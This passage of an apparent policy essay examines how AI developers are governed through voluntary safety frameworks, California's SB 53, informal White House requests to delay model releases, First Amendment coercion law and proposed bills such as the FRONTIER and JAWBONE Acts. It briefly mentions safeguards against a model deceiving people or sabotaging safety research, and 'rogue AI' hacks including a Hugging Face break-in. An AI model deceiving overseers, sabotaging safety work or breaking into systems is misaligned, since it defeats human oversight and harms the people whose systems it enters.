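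SB 53 goes further by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The company still chooses most of the content, but it can now face a penalty for breaking its own rules. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

The first public test came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a high risk for hacking. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that it had no definitive test for this ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but denied breaking the law, according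 to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives companies a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher considers the compliance framework much thinner, with no binding protections attached to its risk levels. The pause promise that Anthropic dropped two months later was part of the voluntary policy.

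ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that California would have no systematic way to verify compliance and depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint did come from a watchdog. The law's reporting duty also has gaps. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, then asked the state to require monitoring of models during development.

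Legislators can close some of these gaps without writing every safety rule themselves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires measurable risk levels and, according to CSIS, outside evaluations in most cases. Illinois now requires independent audits. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but a company can pass easily if its framework requires very little.

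### Whether early promises delay laws

Critics object that voluntary promises let governments delay legislation. Officials can point to an agreement and turn to other problems, while companies gain time to build products and political influence. The EU's hate-speech code postponed a binding law by several years. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, but more than three years later Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI safety law. David Evan Harris, a former member of Meta's responsible AI team, told a Senate committee in 2024 that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth". He had also watched technology companies work privately to weaken state bills.

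Defenders reply that the promises supplied the content of later laws. Anthropic's 2023 policy was a model for the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, and SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic presents SB 53 as formalising practices that responsible developers already followed. Legislators could see that companies were able to write and publish these documents, which made it harder to call the requirement impractical.

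The history of SB 1047, California's stronger bill, counts against the simplest version of the objection. The legislature passed it in 2024, after both sets of promises, so those promises evidently did not stop legislators from passing a demanding bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, as CSIS quotes it, he complained that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, though he may have had other reasons.

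The promises may still have limited what could become law. They gave legislators a workable minimum, and most went no further. CSIS finds that the state bills closest to existing industry practice passed, while the most demanding ones failed. A California legislative committee called SB 53 "very light-touch", and Newsom, who signed it, said it "does a little, not enough".

In early December 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to put "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). A legal limit would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, which would address the company's main reason for dropping its promise to pause.

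## When a government request becomes unlawful coercion

An American company that thinks officials have coerced it can go to court. Its best-developed argument comes from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Officials may persuade a company to stop carrying someone's speech but may not coerce it into doing so, and American courts have been working out the difference for sixty years.

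### Bantam Books: a threat from officials without power

The rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. The commission sent distributors notices on official stationery, listing titles it considered objectionable for readers under 18. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35. In a typical notice, the commission asked the company to cooperate, reminded it that the commission could recommend prosecution, and mentioned that the police had the same list. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the company had done. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed books, collected unsold copies from shops and sent them back.

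Four publishers sued and won. Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein could legally have ignored. The court agreed that ignoring it was legal but found that Silverstein had not complied voluntarily, because "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". It also objected that the commission gave publishers no hearing and that no judge reviewed its lists. The state admitted that several of the listed books were not legally obscene. Officials may still talk privately with a company to help it obey a valid law.

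Justice Harlan, the only dissenter, thought that substantial businesses with competent lawyers could ignore the notices or test them in court. AI developers are far larger and better advised than a Rhode Island book wholesaler, so his argument applies well to them. But a lawyer who confirms that a company may refuse still can't promise that officials won't retaliate.

### NRA v. Vullo: a regulator's offer

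In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a powerful official, Maria Vullo. She ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and told them her department would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Two months later, she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA.

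All nine justices agreed that the NRA had described a First Amendment violation. A plaintiff must point to conduct that a reasonable person could take, in context, as a threat of official action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. It didn't help Vullo that some of the NRA's insurance policies were illegal, or that the insurers were not the ones speaking.

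The court assumed that the NRA's allegations were true, as judges do at that early stage, so it never decided what Vullo had actually said. The NRA eventually lost in 2025, when the federal appeals court in New York dismissed its claim because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to hold Vullo personally liable.

To tell persuasion from coercion, that appeals court asks four questions, which Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* lists and the Supreme Court mentioned approvingly:

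- What words and tone did the official use?
- Did the official have regulatory authority over the company?
- Did the company take the message as a threat?
- Did the official refer to adverse consequences?

No single factor decides a case, and before *Vullo* courts weighed similar facts very differently. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) describes an Illinois sheriff who pressed credit card companies to stop serving the classified-ads site Backpage.com. He had no power to prosecute the companies, and their executives denied that he had coerced them, but an appeals court still ruled against him. Another appeals court found that Senator Elizabeth Warren had not coerced Amazon over a book about Covid-19, because a single senator could not use government power against the company.

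Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that *Vullo* settles this disagreement in favour of a categorical rule that officials may never use threats or inducements to suppress speech, even if the threat is mild or the company ignores it. She admits that the justices wrote as though they were restating settled law, and that at least one scholar reads the decision much more narrowly. Lower courts could also adopt a narrower reading.

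### Murthy v. Missouri: proving who caused the restriction

Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court made coercion claims much harder for most people to bring. During the pandemic, White House officials had pushed Facebook and other platforms to remove what the officials considered misinformation about vaccines. Some of their messages were angry, and they publicly raised the possibility of changing the antitrust laws. Two states and five social media users sued dozens of officials and agencies, asking a judge to forbid such pressure.

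In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, so it did not decide whether federal officials had coerced social media platforms. Standing requires an injury that the plaintiff can trace to the defendant and that a court order would probably remedy.

Each plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on it. This was difficult because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best evidence, but Facebook had begun restricting her before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The plaintiffs also wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show that the pressure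 was likely to continue, but it had largely subsided by the time Hines sued in 2022.

Lakier notes that a company that officials threaten directly doesn't face the same problem, because the threat itself interferes with its freedom to decide. But the people who most want to sue are often users or customers, who rarely know what officials said.

If a security researcher who could not use GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 had sued, they would have had better evidence than the *Murthy* plaintiffs, since OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the release at the government's request. But OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release, so the researcher would have had to prove that access would have come sooner without the request. After the general release thirteen days later, a judge would have had nothing to forbid unless the researcher could show that officials were likely to make a similar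 request.

Compensation for the lost days would also be unavailable. A federal civil-rights statute lets people claim damages from state officials who violate the First Amendment, but Congress has never passed an equivalent for federal officials.

### Was the request to OpenAI coercive?

OpenAI itself would have had standing, so a court could have reached the four questions. The two White House offices that asked for the limit had no authority over the release, but that would not necessarily have protected them. The Illinois sheriff lost even though he had no authority to prosecute the card companies. Lutnick's department could have tried an export order but is not known to have threatened one. The exact words of the request are not public.

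OpenAI's best evidence of coercion would have been that the request came so soon after the order against Anthropic. A reasonable developer could easily have understood even a polite request as a threat.

The government would answer that this reasoning makes every request soon after an enforcement action coercive. Courts are likely to take this objection seriously. Lakier criticises an appeals court for treating the FBI's requests to social media companies as coercive simply because the FBI is powerful. She thinks a judge also needs to know what officials said, how they said it and how the company understood it. On the public evidence, a court could rule either way on the GPT-5.6 request. The calls to Anthropic on 12 June look more coercive, because the company says officials gave it a 90-minute deadline, and officials issued an order that afternoon.

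Either company would have to prove more than coercion to win a First Amendment claim. The rule covers threats meant to punish or suppress speech, and it is not clear that making a company hold back a model counts as suppressing speech.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

Developers can base a First Amendment claim on precedent about computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export rules that restricted posting encryption programs online. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A chatbot's answers look even more like speech, since people read them and the developer has chosen, through training, what the model will discuss and how. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2024 when it described a social media platform's selection of posts as expressive. NetChoice, the trade association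 that brought that case, says AI developers have First Amendment rights too. If so, making a developer wait for official approval would be a *prior restraint*, a limit on speech before publication, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional.

The government can reply that a model takes actions as well as producing text. Nobody reads a model's weights to learn the developer's opinions. If a model breaks into a computer, writing text along the way doesn't make the break-in speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, was not prepared at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

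The Supreme Court has not decided the question for AI models. The government's argument is strong for a narrow safeguard, such as one that stops a model from writing working attacks. It is weaker for delaying the whole product, which also keeps people from asking the model about history or tax law. The justices similarly objected in *Bantam Books* that lists meant to protect young readers had also kept the books from adults.

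### Missouri's demand about rankings of presidents

An official who objects to a chatbot's opinions has a much weaker legal position. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after some chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly declined to rank anyone. Bailey demanded internal records about how the companies shaped such answers. He suggested that they might be breaking state law by deceiving consumers and might lose a federal immunity that protects online services.

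The letters look coercive on three of the four questions, regardless of how the companies perceived them. Bailey could investigate the companies, he wrote in the language of a legal demand, and he named consequences. He was also plainly targeting a viewpoint. His best defence is that an attorney general may ask for documents when he suspects deception. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, so it is hard to see how it could have deceived consumers. Under *Vullo*, an official can't use even a legitimate power to punish a viewpoint.

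Bailey may have wanted different answers more than silence. Lakier says no court has yet ruled on informal pressure to promote speech, but argues that the same rule should apply because the First Amendment also protects the right not to speak.

A request to strengthen a safeguard against hacking has a different purpose, since the official would presumably make it regardless of what the model said about the president. A developer could still win if it showed that safety was a pretext. After the June directive, Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of their earlier dispute over military uses of its models. Proving this would require evidence of what officials were thinking, or evidence that they had left alone a rival with a similar flaw.

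### Administrative law and "final agency action"

A company that can't show an attack on speech may try suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 statute that lets courts overturn federal agency decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. Unless another statute provides for review, the company must challenge a "final agency action". The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and its decision determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences.

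An informal request will usually fail on the second part, because the company remains legally free to refuse. Even a written warning may not be enough. In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out a challenge by sellers of ear candles to warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration. The agency had told the sellers that their candles were unapproved medical devices and that they might face enforcement, but it had not yet committed to acting, and the letters imposed no new duty.

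A developer could argue that a request's practical consequences should count in deciding whether a court can review it. The Supreme Court moved toward this view in 2016, when it let a peat-mining company challenge an official finding that its land contained protected waters, partly because the finding exposed the company to a greater risk of penalties. A court might therefore be able to review a written warning that officials would restrict a model if the developer released it, but almost certainly not a telephone call asking for two more weeks.

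The GPT-5.6 request raises another difficulty because it came from the White House. The act does not cover the president, and courts have held that presidential staff who only advise are not an agency. OpenAI might have had to argue that it was suing an agency before a judge considered the request itself.

### The legality of the June export directive

The order that Anthropic received on 12 June was binding, so the company would not have had the same trouble showing that officials had made a decision. But according to Just Security, the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress exempted decisions under that act from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, though a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or clearly exceeds the department's powers. The second argument rarely succeeds. In 2022 an appeals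 court refused to suspend export restrictions on Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, which had argued that the act did not allow the department to impose them over human rights abuses.

The main legal question in Anthropic's case was whether using a model over the internet is an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick stretched laws about transferring technology to cover mere use. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access to technology under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

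The government could argue that a model's output might itself contain controlled technology, such as the code for an attack. It could also argue that the act lets the department restrict Americans from supporting foreign military intelligence, even if they export nothing. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority plausible while the facts remained unclear.

Either answer would justify a narrower order more easily than the one Lutnick issued. A risk from military intelligence services is a good reason to cut off suspected users, but a weaker reason to cut off every foreigner, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also objects that the government published no criteria. The lack of criteria would help a claim that the government had denied Anthropic a fair procedure.

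Judges might have accepted the order anyway. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), an analysis from a defence research firm, warns that courts give the government considerable leeway on national security. It cites Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. In March some legal commentators expected the label to fail as soon as a court reviewed it, but Anthropic was still fighting it in June. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls before any court had decided whether they were lawful.

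### Why a company with a strong case may not sue

Lawsuits last far longer than the restrictions AI developers have faced so far. Vullo met the Lloyd's executives in 2018, and the Supreme Court ruled six years later. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, and a company that asks for an order and loses has antagonised the officials it is negotiating with.

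Officials also have many other ways to hurt a company. Lakier mentions merger approvals, tax audits and investigations, and thinks these powers often make a lawsuit not worth the trouble, even when the law strongly favours the company. In the cases she describes, the companies under direct pressure mostly stayed out of court. Backpage sued the sheriff and the NRA sued Vullo, but the card companies and insurers did not sue. An AI developer has another reason to hesitate, because a lawsuit over a jailbreak could force it to disclose internal messages about its weakest safeguards.

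Some companies do sue. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, sued the Federal Trade Commission in February 2026 over what it considers burdensome demands for information and attempts to scare off advertisers, according to Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026). Anthropic sued over the supply chain label. Neither company could expect its problem to disappear in two or three weeks, which made waiting more harmful and a lawsuit more attractive.

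### Lakier's proposals and the JAWBONE Act

Lakier wants Congress to let people claim damages from federal officials who coerce the suppression of speech. This would give them a reason to sue after the pressure has ended and ease the standing problem, since they would not have to show that more pressure is likely. She would also require officials, and perhaps companies, to disclose their communications about speech so that those affected can learn what happened. Agencies could set rules for their own staff, as the FBI did in 2024 when it told agents to make clear to platforms that they were offering information, not giving orders. She adds that Congress could reduce the discretion that makes officials' threats credible.

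Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would do some of this, the JAWBONE Act (2026), on 11 June, the day before the export directive. It would forbid federal officials to coerce a broadcaster, online service or AI provider into changing lawful expression. Anyone harmed could sue for compensation and legal costs, though not punitive damages. If the government asked for a dismissal, the judge could allow 30 days of limited evidence-gathering, with one extension of up to 30 more. These provisions address two problems that the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* identifies: private communications are hard to uncover, and courts dismiss cases once officials have left office.

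The bill clearly covers AI companies, but it may not cover a delayed release. It applies when officials want a provider to change what an AI system produces or to limit certain people's use of it. A customer left out of the GPT-5.6 preview could argue that officials had limited its use of the model. The government would reply that nobody can be shut out of a product that has not launched, and that the request had nothing to do with expression. The bill also exempts lawful investigations and enforcement that respect the First Amendment, although the government would have to prove the exemption applied.

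The bill also would not cover a state official such as Bailey. It defines coercion as a harmful act or the threat of one and does not mention promised benefits, although the Supreme Court held in *Vullo* that an inducement can be coercive. Agencies would have to use a central portal to log their messages to AI companies about expression, with an exception for classified information. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, would run the portal.

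Calvert's *The JAWBONE Act* (2026) calls the bill a sensible start. LegiScan's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) shows that it was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-August. Cruz chairs that committee, which should make a hearing easier to get.

### Japan's rules for administrative guidance

Japan regulates informal government requests directly, whether or not they concern speech. Under its Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, officials giving administrative guidance must rely on voluntary cooperation and may not treat a company worse for refusing. Officials who can't or don't intend to use a licensing power may not pressure a company by hinting that they might. Officials giving guidance must also explain what they want and who is responsible, and must generally put the request in writing if the company asks.

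The act built on earlier court decisions. In one case, Tokyo officials held up a building permit while they urged a developer to settle a dispute with its neighbours. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that the delay became unlawful once the developer clearly refused to keep cooperating.

If the United States had rules like those in the Japanese act, OpenAI could have asked for the June request in writing, with a named official and a stated purpose, without having to show that a model is speech. But the act doesn't stop officials from mentioning a power they intend to use. A company would also have to prove that later bad treatment was punishment for refusing, and it may prefer not to accuse a ministry whose goodwill it still needs.

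## Who can see, question and correct a private request

A developer that decides not to sue at least knows what officials asked of it. Its customers, its rivals and the public may hear of the request only if someone involved talks. To judge whether officials used their influence well, outsiders would need to ask:

1. Did anyone record the request?
2. Did officials give reasons?
3. Could the outsiders it affected respond?
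4. Could anyone independent review it?
5. Did someone answer for the result?

Officials can test a model thoroughly and still leave all five questions unanswered. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), a commentary from an American nonprofit that runs industry self-regulation schemes, distinguishes review from accountability. In a review, officials and companies exchange information and identify risks. Accountability usually also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to compare a company's conduct with its promises.

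### Four decisions compared

The last column of the table covers an ordinary published rule, the FDA's 2015 rule on antibiotics in animal feed.

| Question | Export directive to Anthropic | GPT-5.6 request | August framework | FDA antibiotics rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded? | Yes, in a signed letter, but not the calls before it | OpenAI disclosed it; officials published no record | Yes, but unpublished | Yes, in the Federal Register |
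| Reasons? | Briefly, in the letter | Mostly through unnamed sources | None published for its terms | Yes, at length |
| Could outsiders respond? | No | No | A few leading developers saw a draft | Anyone could comment |
| Independent review? | Courts, within narrow limits | Almost none | None known | Courts |
| Who answered for it? | Lutnick, and Kessler before a House committee | The White House said the decision was OpenAI's | Several agencies, with none in charge | The FDA |

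The export directive was the harshest of the three AI decisions and also the easiest to trace. When Lutnick relaxed it for Mythos 5, he wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). He gave no evidence for this conclusion, but Congress knew whom to ask for it. The request to OpenAI was milder, but no official has publicly taken responsibility for it.

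### How both sides can avoid blame

Officials who ask in private can later deny that they decided anything, as the White House did over GPT-5.6. They can call a harmful delay the company's choice, and if a released model causes harm, they can say they never approved it.

A company can exploit the same ambiguity. Suppose a developer discovers shortly before a launch that one of its safeguards isn't ready, and would rather not tell investors. If an official has mildly asked for more time, the developer can announce that it is waiting at the government's request. Customers then blame the government for the delay and don't learn about the safeguard. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this in June, but if it had, outsiders would have had no record to check.

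Responsibility is unclear inside the government too. Bessent received Amazon's complaint about Fable 5, although Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that he does not directly oversee AI testing. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, calls this style of decision "Governance by Phone Call". His example is an earlier version of the June executive order, which Trump withdrew hours before the planned signing, reportedly because Sacks had argued against it. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross, the national cyber director, had advance notice. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained to Axios that there was "far too much confusion", for the country as well as for developers, over how the White House vets models.

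### People outside the conversation

A delay affects customers most immediately. The companies left out of the GPT-5.6 preview could not tell officials how waiting would harm them, even if they had wanted the model to repair their own software. Foreign governments are in a similar position. British officials had no say when ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from UK AISI, although people in Britain would be using those models. Developers that did not attend the August meeting have to guess at rules that might apply to them.

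The public has a different interest, because it bears the risk if officials ask for too little. Suppose testers find a serious flaw and officials accept a promise to fix it after the launch. People whose bank relies on vulnerable software would never know. The developer has no reason to complain about a lenient deal, so this kind of mistake is less likely to become public than an excessive demand. Almost everything known about the 2026 cases became public because a company objected to a restriction.

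### The testing centre's independence

A government tester that published its findings could correct some of this. CAISI, now called CAISSI, used to publish reports on what leading models could do. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop, citing national security (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says some critics fear political decisions on matters such as bioweapons, or findings softened to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and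 perhaps more money.

The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force (he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence") and had asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

An October report supports the former officials' account. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

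Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. If they also supervise the testers, officials who want a delay can influence the evidence for it. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers in the Fable 5 dispute praised safeguards that other officials had considered too weak. Researchers may find it harder to disagree with officials who supervise them. But the centre was never fully independent, because it already belonged to the department that issued the export order.

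### Money, staff and expertise

The centre receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News, even less than the operating budget Axios reported in the summer. ABC News says this is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That implies a British budget of around $80 million, close to what the Institute for Progress thinks the American centre needs.

It has also lacked steady leadership. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, its parent institute, has been filling in. Even a well-run centre would have trouble recruiting. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Axios that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government.

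ONCD has 85 full-time employees, and Trump's budget would cut its funding by $3 million. Cairncross told senators at his confirmation that he had no "technical background in cyber", though several cybersecurity professionals endorsed him, including the office's first director. Government Executive (2026) reported a significant fall in morale, which people familiar with the office attributed partly to doubts about how it was handling AI and hacking. A small office can call in experts from elsewhere in government, but without them ONCD's staff would struggle to judge a developer's claim that a jailbreak is harmless.

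Congress has had little success in getting explanations. In August it began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, and ABC News reported that it had received no answer by November. *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) shows that the committee's senior Democrat was still pressing Lutnick about unanswered requests in October. Members of the minority party generally can't force an official to reply. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas.

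### The case for confidentiality

Officials have good reasons to keep some of these conversations private. If a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, announcing the flaw before its maker fixes it would help attackers. The same applies to a working jailbreak. Developers also show officials unreleased products, and a rival could learn a lot from a test report.

Ordinary rulemaking is slow as well. The FDA took about a year and a half to turn its antibiotics proposal into a final rule, while OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in less than five months. An official who had to publish a proposal and wait for comments would usually be too late to affect the model that prompted the proposal.

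Candour may be the hardest benefit of privacy to replace. Developers know their own weaknesses best and will share less if they expect to read about them in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A company worried about a rival's model may also stay silent if its name will become public. Either side can back down in private without embarrassment, so it is easier for officials to drop a mistaken request.

Most of these reasons justify withholding only particular details, often only for a while. Once the software maker has repaired a flaw, attackers gain much less from reading about it. Revealing that officials asked for a delay is rarely dangerous in itself, and OpenAI disclosed the June request as soon as it began to comply. Protecting candour does require longer secrecy, but mainly for what the company told officials and much less for what officials demanded in return.

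The administration has also kept other information private. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued federal agencies over the August framework. The group sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but exempts several kinds of secrets. The two sides reached an agreement that month. ONCD later wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

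### Remedies that keep the secrets

The easiest improvement would be to log contacts between officials and companies. For each request, an official would record the date, the model, what the government asked for and how the company replied. The log could stay secret at first and still be available to an investigator later. An official could avoid the log by dropping a hint over lunch, so companies should keep their own logs, which an investigator could compare with the official ones.

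Written reasons would help, even if they were only a paragraph long. A specific reason, such as "we want two weeks to repair these systems", sets a test for when the delay should end. Officials who can write only "security concerns" may notice that their case is weak. If they fear a leak, they could put the sensitive evidence in a classified annex.

Requests should also expire. The ECB's dividend request had an end date from the start, but nobody published one for the limit on GPT-5.6. If a request lapsed after 14 days unless an official renewed it with fresh reasons, a busy office could not keep a company waiting by forgetting about the request. A company eager to please officials may still wait after the request has lapsed.

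Publishing a private request after a delay would give outsiders their first chance to respond, though too late to change the decision. The delay has to be fixed in advance, because officials who choose when to publish will tend to choose a time that suits them. Some flaws take longer to repair than others, so officials would need a way to extend the delay, preferably by convincing someone outside their office.

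An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can read secret files and publish a summary. The FDIC's inspector general did this for the pressure over tax-refund loans, but only after the banks had left the business. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine the testing centre and the export bureau. White House offices such as ONCD, which helped make the GPT-5.6 request, have no inspector general. Inspectors general are also weaker than they were. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a left-leaning think tank, counts 17 whom Trump fired and 28 inspector general offices without a Senate-confirmed head.

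A congressional committee whose members and staff have security clearances could oversee the White House too. It could receive the log within days and question the officials in a closed session. However, members of the president's party may not want to investigate thoroughly, and members who find something wrong can't simply make it public. A committee would be most useful if the law entitled members of both parties to see the log.

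### Replacing requests with statutory powers

Congress could also give officials a formal power and limit how they use it. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as referred to two House committees. In August, one sponsor was seeking a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

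The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The secretary could act in two stages:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The secretary must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close, which the secretary must then explain in writing. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can get a hearing before the Commerce Department, where the secretary has to show adequate evidence.
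- A final order needs a written finding with the facts behind it. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The secretary must publish it, with redactions if necessary, and the developer can challenge it in court.

Either kind of order must state what would bring it to an end, and congressional committees must receive a copy within three days.

This would answer most of the five questions for a long restriction and fewer for a short one. A provisional order would have lasted long enough to cover the limits on either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Until a final order followed, courts could review the provisional one only on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The secretary would have to publish a decision to lift the order early, but not the order itself. The secretary alone would also decide what counts as imminent, because the bill defines the word as "present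 or impending" and requires the secretary only to consult the department's new head of AI security.

The bill relies on outsiders for everyday oversight. Large developers would need an annual independent audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need continuing assessments by a licensed organisation, which would report at least every six months. Companies would publish the reports and explain each redaction. The public could comment on the detailed rules before they took effect. However, the bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers in these areas.

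Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, asks for broader government powers. Officials or testers they license would examine every frontier model, and the government could block a release, or even training inside a company, if it posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow a defined process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Amodei, who runs the company that received the June directive, also wants every frontier developer to host evaluators with access similar to an employee's, a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and limits on how fast the industry advances.

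"Unacceptable" leaves officials much more discretion than "imminent" and "catastrophic". In the newsletter commentary *AI*, Parekh (2026) argues that the plan comes close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was near. If the agency published its capability thresholds in advance, it would use most of that discretion in writing them, and everyone could see them and object. If it judged each model separately, developers would have to guess again, as they did in June. Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, was narrower. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), it used the same damage and casualty figures as the FRONTIER Act.

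A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give officials less discretion over which models the government examines. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, any developer that uses more than a set amount of computation would have to submit its model to the Energy Department for testing before release. Officials could not excuse a friendly company or single out an unfriendly one, but the threshold may miss a dangerous model that took little computation to train.

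None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A political scientist told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto AI regulation.

A new statute could also make private requests more effective. A commerce secretary who can stop a model for 45 days without going before a judge can telephone a developer, ask for a two-week pause and expect it to agree. The FRONTIER Act would address this by making its orders the only way for any official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt, but is unlikely to do so after agreeing to a request. An official could also avoid the clause by citing a lesser danger. The bill requires reports to Congress about orders but not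 about private requests, so it would still need a log of contacts between officials and developers.

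## Regulatory capture and unequal treatment

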